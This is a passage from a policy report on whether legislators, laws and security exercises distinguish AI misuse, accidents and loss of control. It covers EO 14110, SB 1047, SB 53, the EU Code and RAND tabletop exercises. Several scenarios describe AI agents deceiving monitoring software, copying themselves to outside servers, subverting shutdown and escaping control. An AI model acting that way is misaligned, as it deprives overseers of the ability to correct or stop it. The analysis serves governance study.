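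Committees also often listed remedies separately from risks. Texas's council wanted risk assessments for "high-risk" AI, and Connecticut's group suggested an AI academy for citizens. Georgia, New Jersey, Oregon and Washington all called for some form of human oversight, but only one of the 18 reports named loss of human agency as a risk, so at least three of these four committees proposed the safeguard without naming that danger. They may have wanted a person to catch biased or mistaken decisions, which is sensible but different from keeping control of a system that resists it. The counts may also understate what committees had in mind, because proposing a safeguard did not count as mentioning a risk.

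If a report doesn't say which risk a remedy is for, nobody can show that the committee chose a remedy for the wrong risk. The vagueness could come from confusion, but also from haste, compromise or a lack of interest. The reports were vague about much more than risks. Some committees never defined AI, and Georgia's urged the legislature to keep updating state law without saying which laws.

Politicians sometimes prefer to be vague. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, traced how AI laws passed in three states between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, supporters of a bill on algorithms that assess defendants before trial first argued that the algorithms could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the bill's sponsor began to stress that nobody could see how the algorithms weighed each factor. The legislature dropped a requirement to show that the algorithms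 were free of bias, then passed the bill unanimously. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that "lack of specificity may be a strategy" for getting a first law passed, though it may make the law harder to implement. There is no sign that the state committees had such a plan, but the Idaho case is a reason not to treat every vague phrase as a failure to understand.

### How much weight 18 reports can bear

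With only 18 reports, each one changes a percentage by more than five points. If the researcher had overlooked AI pursuing its own goals in two reports, the share would rise from zero to 11%, still far below 48%. The figure for weapons and mass harm is less certain, because two overlooked reports would raise it from 17% to 28%.

Such mistakes are possible because one person did most of the matching and the categories require judgement. A remark about "unintended consequences", for example, could fit several categories or none. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally tested whether people outside their team can reliably sort new risks with their scheme.

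The reports are also old for this field. Vermont's dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and at least half of the 18 are from 2024. They cannot show what the same committees would write after the events of 2026. The study covers only states that were interested enough in AI to appoint a committee and publish its findings, so it doesn't show what legislators elsewhere thought.

Migineishvili and colleagues did not interview the committees' members, and they warn that the members' personal views remain unknown. Members negotiate what goes into a report, so some may have worried about AI systems beyond human control but failed to persuade the others to include them. Others may have thought the subject was a matter for the federal government.

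### Surveys that asked about effects

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, following up an earlier experiment on how legislators respond to different messages about AI. They received answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Staff could answer on a legislator's behalf. The respondents resembled state legislators generally on most of the measures the researchers checked, but Republicans were overrepresented, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

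Of the officials surveyed, 96% agreed that AI should be carefully managed. When they had to choose between two statements, 73% said its "social and ethical risks" were a major concern, rather than fairly easy to address. That phrase could cover a biased hiring tool, a fraudster's fake video or many other things, so it is unclear from the answers which threat worried them.

The survey then asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks in policing, the automation of work, autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and online recommendations. The question about cars mentioned concerns that their AI systems are "vulnerable to malfunctioning or being hacked", which combines an accident risk with a misuse risk. About three in ten respondents in each party thought that the risks of self-driving cars outweighed the benefits. Here the researchers had put both risks in one question, so the answers don't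 show whether respondents were thinking of faulty software, hackers or both. The question about weapons mentioned danger and a reckless arms race, but no question asked about AI systems that people could no longer stop.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) had a larger sample. It surveyed elected officials of counties, towns and townships in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2023, with 524 and 504 complete responses. Between the two surveys, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

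Most of their questions were about whether AI would increase or decrease something between 2025 and 2050, and no question dealt with loss of control. Across both waves, 83% of respondents expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 64% worse data security. Each of these outcomes can have several causes. Data security would suffer if criminals used AI to break into a town's computers, or if the town's own chatbot gave out residents' records by mistake. More than half of respondents thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely, but they were not asked whether someone would start it deliberately or a system malfunction would cause it.

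The policy questions had the same limitation. For example, 72% supported regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair". An official could agree because of worries about crashes or about racial bias, or without seeing any difference between the two.

Neither survey's multiple-choice questions could therefore detect conflation. To detect it, researchers would have to describe a harm and ask what caused it, or which of several measures would have prevented it. For instance, they could give officials the three versions of the hospital attack and ask them to match each with a safeguard. Open questions might also work. Hatz and colleagues asked respondents to explain in their own words why they thought AI's effect up to 2100 would be good or bad, and researchers could sort those explanations by cause.

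Just over half of the local officials said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and about a quarter answered "don't know" to the questions on war and international conflict. As with the congressional staff of 2023, these answers are not evidence of confusion. The officials also had little occasion to learn about AI, as 57% thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about it in the next few years. The results may not apply to people with more specialised jobs, such as the national security practitioners whom other researchers surveyed later.

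Reports that lawmakers are confused about AI may also refer to a different kind of confusion. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* describes "confusion and indecision" among the 40 state legislators who answered a poll in March 2026. The disagreement it reports is over who should regulate AI. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to do it, while 40% of Republicans preferred the states and 28% the federal government. Axios reports no results that distinguish between misuse, accidents and loss of control.

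## How orders, laws and codes defined the threats, 2023 to 2025

The wording of a law is better evidence of confusion than a multiple-choice survey, because drafters have to decide which harms a definition covers and what triggers a duty, and committees often leave a record of their changes. Between October 2023 and September 2025, governments and legislators produced seven prominent texts on the most capable AI models. In six of them, the drafters named both misuse and some form of loss of control, usually as separate items, but mostly attached the same duties to both. They were much less careful to distinguish accidents from loss of control.

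### The US order and the Bletchley Declaration

President Joe Biden (2023), in *Executive Order 14110*, regulated the "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

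The weapons example is plainly misuse. The cyber example usually would be too, although the wording doesn't require a human attacker. The evasion example sets a much lower bar than this report's definition of loss of control, because a model that is good at evasion could meet it even if no one had lost control of it.

All three examples came under one reporting duty. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected them, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. As an interim rule, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Biology was the only danger with its own threshold. Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests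 on a short list of subjects, which included biological weapons and "self-replication or propagation".

Outside the reporting duty, Biden gave misuse far more attention than loss of control. He told the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, and had officials draw up a screening system for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Cloud providers were to report foreign customers who trained models that could be useful for cyberattacks. He set out no comparable programme for models that evade control. One sentence in the definition also fits only misuse, because it covers models whose safeguards try to stop "users from taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities", whereas a model could evade its developer without any user exploiting it.

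Other parts of the order address accidents. Biden warned that "mistakes by or misuse of AI" could harm patients, and he asked the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to assess whether AI made it more vulnerable to failures as well as attacks. These passages suggest that the drafters understood the difference between a malfunction and a crime.

They may simply have found evasion less urgent. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) later described it as an "as-yet speculative risk". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called all three dangers "somewhat speculative" in a 2023 CNAS commentary and said that the best models already showed early signs of the abilities involved. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling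 Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Two days after Biden signed the order, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they agreed that substantial risks may arise from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This separates misuse from everything else, but "issues of control" is loose enough to include both the hospital's maintenance agent, which a technician switched off, and the escaped agents that nobody could stop. The loose wording had no direct legal effect because the declaration has no trigger and imposes no duties. The wording may have helped governments as different as those of China and the United States to agree on a text.

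### A licence that ignored loss of control

In April 2024, the US senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed requiring developers of the largest models to get a federal licence before release. Their proposal, archived as AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covers biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It uses Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations but omits his example of a model evading human control. The licensing body could consider only whether a model had "sufficient safeguards against the four identified risks". It would have had no clear ground to refuse a licence for a model found to have deceived its testers and tried to copy itself elsewhere, unless the copying involved a cyberattack.

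The sponsors were open about their focus on misuse. In the press release *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, Romney said the aim was to prevent "foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing advanced AI", and King also spoke of bad actors. Romney mentioned risks to "our humanity at large", which a reader might take to include runaway AI, but his next sentence was the quoted one about bad actors.

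The following month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote to Romney's office. MIRI is a Berkeley non-profit that considers smarter-than-human AI a threat to humanity's existence. MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" but asked the senators to also cover the risk that a model causes a catastrophe when well-meaning people use it. It wanted developers to test for "model autonomy", meaning dangerous behaviour that comes from the model itself.

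MIRI's letter explains why the same test will not always work for both misuse and autonomy. To test for misuse, a developer can ask experts which actions would be most dangerous and then see whether a person with the model can carry them out. A test for autonomy has to establish everything the model might do, which is much harder. A licence required before release comes early enough to keep a model from terrorists, but a model that acts on its own could do harm earlier, during training or internal testing. MIRI did see some overlap in security, since measures that stop thieves from taking a model's weights will probably also help, at least at first, to stop the model from sending them out itself.

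This omission was probably deliberate. The senators described their subject as national security and told the oversight body to report to Congress on "unforeseen challenges and new risks". None of the four claimed that safeguards against terrorists would also deal with a model nobody could control. MIRI, which had good reason to point out any misunderstanding, treated the gap as a matter of scope.

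### California's vetoed bill

The most revealing drafting history belongs to SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which could take four forms:

- mass casualties from a CBRN weapon
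- mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a crime if a human did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

The harm counted if a model "caused or materially enabled" it, which covers both a model that does the damage itself and one that helps a terrorist do it. The cyberattack clause is just as explicit, covering both a model that conducts an attack and one that gives someone precise instructions for it.

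The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarises the March 2024 version of the bill, which was worded differently. Under that version, a developer could not begin training if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" might use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. The equivalent ban on release mentioned only an individual, so it would not have applied to a model that its developer expected to cause critical harm by itself, even though the developer would have been barred from training that model.

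By June, the drafters had replaced this with a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The change closed the gap, but perhaps only by luck, since it was part of a wider rewrite. Still, the March draft had named the model itself as a possible source of harm, so the drafters were not treating loss of control as a kind of misuse.

Two committees described the bill differently. In April, the Senate committee called its central concern the harm that powerful models could do "in the hands of malicious actors". Eleven weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) presented an amended version as a framework for oversight in the face of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", a phrase from an open letter by AI company employees. Both versions dealt with both threats, but each committee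 emphasised a different one. A drawback of bundling the threats is that legislators could vote for the same bill with different dangers in mind. Opponents noticed the loss-of-control provisions too. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained of "imagined threats of machines run amok".

The duties were mostly the same for every threat. The one important exception was that a developer had to be able to shut down its model and all the copies it controlled, which matters most when a system misbehaves by itself. This duty would have done little about the escaped agents in the hospital story, because the firm no longer controlled the copies. Operators of large computing clusters also had to be able to shut down a customer's models, but only if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. A few rented servers in each of a dozen countries would have fallen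 well short of that threshold.

The bill also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" separately from the theft or escape of weights, the failure of controls, and unauthorised use. The planned Board of Frontier Models was to include experts on CBRN weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, with one seat for each, which suggests that the legislature saw these as separate problems.

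In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected to selecting models by their cost and computing power, not to grouping the threats. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for whether a system operates in a "high-risk" environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.

Newsom's first objection has some merit for misuse, and Biden's lower threshold for biological models addressed the same worry. Newsom's second objection applies better to accidents than to the harms the bill covered. A faulty agent is more dangerous in a hospital than in a toy shop, but a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous wherever someone can reach it, and a model that escapes during testing has not been deployed. Newsom wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" and never mentioned autonomous systems. He may have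 misjudged which remedy fits which threat, or he may just have wanted a different kind of law. Other bills already addressed most of the dangers he listed, such as deepfakes and lost privacy.

### The European code and two American texts of 2025

The European Union published its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI in July 2025. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Chin lists the Code's four systemic risks as CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must assess and mitigate each of them for any model the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The same trigger and general procedure apply to all four risks, but a company must assess each one separately.

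The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in their playbook for Apollo Research, point out that a loss that meets this definition is not necessarily irreversible. The definition is therefore easier to meet than the one in the International AI Safety Report. The Code's four risks do not include ordinary malfunctions, but the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as medical devices.

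California tried again in September 2025 with SB 53, also by Wiener, and this time Newsom signed it. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by what the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) calls "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The law does not require that control be hard to regain, so this too is a lower bar than the definition used here, though the threshold for harm is high.

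SB 53 relies on disclosure more than its predecessor did. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, which partly addresses MIRI's point that a model can be dangerous before its release. But SB 53 dropped its predecessor's shutdown duty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that an earlier draft would only have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down. Congress took up the idea of a shutdown duty in 2026 with the AI Kill Switch Act.

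In the same month, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 hearings, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for several kinds of "adverse" incident. It lists loss of control separately from an adversary's use of AI as a weapon, two threats that Blumenthal had conflated in 2023.

The bill is much less careful about accidents. Stix and colleagues reproduce its definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which has seven alternatives. One is a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", which is clearly a loss of control. Another is a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". The hospital's maintenance agent did that when it attacked the live server, and so does a shop's chatbot that offers a discount against its instructions. The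 definition mentions harm to humanity only in the last alternative, on unpredictable behaviour, and on the natural reading the others don't require it.

The senators may have wanted a broad definition, which makes some sense for a testing programme because small deviations can be early signs of worse ones. But the bill's definition counts many ordinary accidents as loss of control, so a reader who learned the term from it would have a poor idea of what the experts at the senators' hearings feared.

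### The seven texts compared

| Text | Threats named | Do they share a trigger? | Do duties differ by threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (rescinded) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control; accidents in other sections | Yes, computing power, with a lower threshold for biological models | Same reporting duty, but extra measures against misuse |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Misuse and "issues of control" | No trigger | No duties |
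| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework, April 2024 (proposal) | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | Yes, computing power and a model's purpose | No; loss of control is absent |
| SB 1047, August 2024 (vetoed) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous crimes, other grave harms | Yes, computing power and cost | Mostly the same; the shutdown duty matters most for systems acting by themselves |
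| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Yes, the model's classification | Same procedure, applied to each risk |
| SB 53, September 2025 (law) | CBRN weapons, autonomous crimes and cyberattacks, evasion of control | Yes for published plans; no for incident reports | Yes, for incident reports |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Loss of control, use as a weapon, threats to infrastructure and others | Yes, computing power | No, one testing programme |

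### A terrorist's helper and a model that evades its developer

Suppose a company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. In one case, a terrorist gets the released model to give expert help with a pathogen. In another, while employees are using the model, it deceives the company's monitoring software and copies itself to an outside server.

The 2023 order would have treated the two cases almost identically. Because of the model's size, the company would have had to report to the government before either event took place. Those reports would have had to include any results from its own tests showing that the model could help build a biological weapon or copy itself. Neither event would have required an immediate report, because the order had no system for urgent incidents. The company might have disclosed the escape in its next report on who held the model's weights.

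The order's other measures would have helped mainly against the terrorist, who might have been caught when buying DNA from a supplier that screened its customers. Screening might also have stopped an escaped model from buying DNA, but nothing in the order would have helped the company find its missing copy.

SB 53 treats the two cases differently once something has gone wrong. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists four kinds of critical safety incident: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it. Deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but nobody has to be hurt.

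The company would therefore probably have to report the deceptive model within 15 days, even if it recovered the copy before any harm was done. If there was an imminent danger to life, it would have to alert an authority within 24 hours. Unless the terrorist's plot involved stolen weights, the company would have to report it only after an attack on the scale of a catastrophic risk, and not if the police made an arrest in time. The California Legislature also let members of the public report incidents, under the same definition.

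So the law gives the state an earlier warning of loss of control than of weapons misuse. The 2023 order did the opposite, and the result is odd given the claim that legislators see only bad actors. It may be unintended. SB 1047 covered unauthorised use that raised the risk of a critical harm, which would arguably have included a foiled plot.

SB 53 also lists "loss of control" among its incidents without defining it. If a patient died because the maintenance agent had locked the hospital's files, a prosecutor could argue that the contractor lost control of a frontier model for several minutes. The developer's lawyers could answer that the agent malfunctioned and a technician switched it off. The lawyers would be right under the definitions used in this report, but the law doesn't settle the question.

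### New names for the safety institutes

Governments also defined the threats when they told their AI institutes what to work on. In February 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, the government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. All of the named risks are forms of misuse. But the announcement was a poor guide to the institute's understanding of the risks, because the institute continued to study how to keep control of AI systems and that summer launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

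The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for back doors and other hidden malicious behaviour in foreign AI systems. A foreign developer might plant a back door on purpose, so this remit was also mainly about hostile people.

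South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 with a remit that closely matches the three threats in this report. The Korean government said the institute would address risks from AI's technical limitations, human misuse and loss of control. The South Korean, British and American governments had all attended the Bletchley summit and had access to much the same research, so the narrower British and American descriptions look like political choices about emphasis. Britain and the United States had both recently decided to talk more about security and growth and less about safety.

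### Was the bundling a mistake?

Most of this bundling was deliberate, judging by the signs set out earlier (separate definitions, separate duties or a stated reason). The 2023 order, SB 1047, the EU Code and SB 53 all gave weapons and uncontrolled systems separate entries. There was also a practical reason to use a common trigger. MIRI, which thought thresholds based on capabilities would be better, conceded that nobody can know what a model will be capable of until after it is trained. A government that wants to hear about a model early therefore has little except its size to judge it by.

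Regulators can also use some tests to learn about both misuse and loss of control. Uuk and colleagues note that a model's ability to persuade people or to copy itself matters for both.

A single approach to misuse and loss of control has a weakness, because the evidence for the two threats differs. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for loss of control as only "weakly plausible", mostly because the experiments were too artificial to show how systems behave in real use. They argue that regulators should not hold such different risks to one standard of proof, because loss of control may look less well supported than a simpler risk that is no more dangerous. Newsom's insistence on "empirical evidence and science" and the Commerce Department's preference for demonstrable risks favour action on misuse in practice, though both sound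 neutral. An official who understood the difference between the two threats could still leave out loss of control on those grounds.

Well-drafted definitions are weaker evidence of what the legislators who voted on them understood. Legislative lawyers shape most bills, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group whose staff knew these distinctions well, co-sponsored SB 1047. Blumenthal could have put his name to a clear list in 2025 and still been as unclear about the details as he was in July 2023.

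Conflation is a more plausible explanation for the blurred line between accidents and loss of control. The drafters of the Bletchley Declaration, SB 53 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill used wording that could cover both a brief malfunction and a permanent escape, and gave no sign that they had noticed. Researchers were little help because they had not agreed on a definition either. This matters most when a duty or power depends on the term. A broad definition does little harm if it only decides what the Department of Energy should test for, but the same words in a law that lets officials shut systems down could apply to every maintenance agent that attacks the wrong server.

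## Hearings, crisis exercises and a survey of security officials, 2025 to mid-2026

People drafting a law can decide which threats it covers, but officials in a crisis have to work out which threat they are facing, often with little evidence. In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND began running tabletop exercises that put current and former US officials in that position. Participants had to match a response to a cause, which the earlier surveys of local officials never required, and they did this fairly well. We can learn less about confusion from a large 2026 survey of security practitioners, partly because the institute that ran it described some of the results inaccurately.

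### An attack without a known attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

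In the first turn, participants learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had confirmed that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack without anyone controlling them. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories for unknown reasons.

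In all four runs, participants spent part of the first turn debating who the attacker was, because the answer changed what they wanted to do.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
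| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |

Participants thought they could not combine these responses, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to help contain an AI agent. So participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

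Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, participants in every run wanted to cooperate with other countries, including China, and said it would help to have a back channel to Beijing already in place. They also wanted ways to strike back at the agents, from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Many doubted that existing capabilities were enough and thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. The second turn therefore fits this report's definition of loss of control.

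### Missing facts and mixed-up threats

An official who doesn't know who is behind an attack can still understand that a hostile government and an escaped AI system call for different responses. Confusing the two threats would lead an official to choose badly even after learning the cause, for example by threatening to retaliate against a government for the actions of AI agents that no government controlled.

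Participants in RAND's exercise mostly lacked facts. Their preferred response changed with their assumption about the attacker, so they were not treating misuse and loss of control as the same problem. In the second turn they still wanted to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis, but that was a sensible response to a separate danger.

Better investigators might not always find the missing facts. CNAS (2026) points out that a model compromised by an adversary may behave much like a misaligned one. Officials who saw only an agent's behavior might be unable to tell whether someone had tampered with it.

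The suspects also overlap. If a Chinese laboratory built an agent that escaped and launched the attack, the attack would have come from China and a rogue AI would have carried it out. Participants asked for ways to trace an agent's origin or owner and to find out whether an attack was accidental or intentional. They would need both in this case, because tracing the agent to a Chinese laboratory would not show that Beijing had ordered the attack.

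The choice between "accidental" and "intentional" doesn't show whether an attack that no person intended came from an agent like the hospital's maintenance agent or from one like the escaped agents. An official would need to know which before deciding whether to contact a technician or the Chinese government. The two-way choice may be RAND's summary rather than the participants' own wording, so it is weak evidence that they missed this distinction.

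The exercise has other limits as evidence about officials. RAND's table of participants lists only 17 current or former officials among the 50, 11 of them in the same run. Most of the others were analysts, and another run had one official and nine junior analysts. Smith and colleagues don't report the officials' answers separately. They invited officials whose work involved AI or who had shown an interest in it, and some from agencies that an AI crisis might affect, so the officials who took part probably knew more about AI than officials in general.

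RAND also gave participants much of the answer. Its outline of the first turn mentions shutting down systems to contain AI agents, and the briefing in the second turn named the culprit. Participants showed that they could respond sensibly to a loss of control once they were told about it, but they might not have recognised one unaided. RAND designed the exercise to find out what information and plans a government would need, not to test how well participants understood the threats. It paid for the work from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund work on extreme risks from AI. RAND says its donors have no influence over findings.

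### A pandemic that began with an accident

RAND's report on another exercise, Viral Uplift, is also titled *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). It describes ten runs with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and specialists. RAND presents the exercise as one about the misuse of AI to create new biological threats. But the pandemic in its scenario starts when someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, while several governments and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons.

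This is a different kind of accident from the one at the hospital. The AI system may have designed the virus exactly as its user asked, and the failure came later, when people did not contain it. Keeping dangerous capabilities out of models could help prevent both the leak and the weapons programmes, whereas better laboratory safety would have prevented only the leak and deterrence could work only on the people who wanted weapons.

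Participants disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on particular threat actors. The accidental release is a reason to restrict models, since intelligence agencies watching for terrorists could easily overlook a careless researcher. RAND's summary doesn't record whether anyone made this argument. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against an outbreak whatever its cause. Viral Uplift is therefore weaker evidence than Robot Insurgency of whether participants could distinguish the threats, even though it had more than twice as many participants.

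We learn even less from exercises on a single threat. At the 2025 Munich Security Conference, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, presented senior leaders from several countries with a scenario about malicious actors misusing AI in biology (NTI, 2025). Given that scenario, a participant who considered only malicious actors would not have been making a mistake.

### What 111 practitioners feared most

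Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, just before the break-in at Hugging Face, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed people who work or have worked in national security. The institute sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). It recruited participants through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and offered each $150. Sixteen answered in an interview.

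All the respondents were based in the United States, and 87% had served in its government. Of those, 47% had worked in the Defense Department and 17% in Congress or one of its support agencies. That 17% is only about 16 people, so the survey reflects the views of security staff much more than those of legislators.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI before scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, supported the survey and was a project partner. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. They also listed the answer options in the same order for everyone, which may have favoured those near the top.

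In ranking the three biggest threats that AI poses to US national security, 72% of respondents included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Security weaknesses in AI systems and "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" tied for third at 39%.

Ceding agency is passive loss of control, which the state committees had hardly mentioned. The security practitioners may have been more alert to it, but much of the difference could be because they picked it from a list, while the committees had to think of it themselves.

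Security practitioners reasonably put misuse first, since much of their work concerns adversaries, but the answers to the survey's optional sections suggest that many of them also consider other AI risks. Among the 42 people who answered the section on nuclear weapons, 62% put mistaken or ambiguous AI-assisted warnings among the top three risks, and the same share chose people's tendency to trust automated advice under time pressure. Both are accident risks, and in written comments respondents feared accidental nuclear use more than a deliberate attack. Among the 25 people who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, the main worry was again misuse, because AI makes such weapons easier to acquire.

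One question in the cybersecurity section was whether operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope. Of those who answered, 48% said this "depends entirely on implementation", and none were highly confident that operators could. The hospital cases show that the 48% gave a good answer.

The institute also asked respondents what the US national security community most fails to understand about AI. They said that it underestimates the pace of progress, lacks technical expertise and relies too heavily on companies' claims. Some thought it treats AI as a tool to buy rather than as a change in the whole strategic environment. The institute's summary of these answers does not list confusing misuse, accidents and loss of control as a theme. Some respondents did say that misalignment and loss of control get too little attention, which is a complaint about neglect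 rather than confusion.

These answers are indirect evidence of confusion, but they are the most direct the survey offers, because people who know the community well were describing its misunderstandings. Someone who had confused two threats would be unlikely to notice colleagues doing the same. The team also used language models to help find the themes before checking them against the full answers, and may have left out rarer complaints. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that the fixed choices elsewhere in the survey may have limited what respondents could say about "causes and mechanisms leading to risk".

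That leaves little support for the unattributed quotation introducing the project on the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer* page, which says that security leaders and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language" about risks. This may be true, but to show it, the institute would have needed to ask both groups the same questions and compare how they used the terms.

### How the institute described its own questions

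The survey's most quoted number, 33%, is easy to misread. It is respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the estimates ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, misreported the median estimate as a share of respondents, saying that 33% expected this to happen. A reader would conclude that two-thirds did not expect it, but about half of the respondents thought the chance was one in three or higher. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili overstated the result. Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes her as saying that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate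 outside human control within ten years, which a median of 33% doesn't support.

A bigger problem is that the press release and the full report define loss of control differently. The press release describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which means a permanent loss. The full report says only that the question was about AI that operates outside human control, a looser definition that even the hospital's maintenance agent might briefly have met. The full report's appendices contain extra results, data checks and limitations, but no questionnaire that would settle which description is right.

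The survey's respondents don't seem to have understood "loss of control" as meaning catastrophe. Asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, only 26% put it at 10% or higher, and most put it below 5%. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. These estimates are much lower than those for AI outside human control, even though they cover longer periods than the ten years in that question. Many respondents were probably imagining a temporary or limited loss of control, or thought that uncontrolled systems would do less damage than AI researchers fear.

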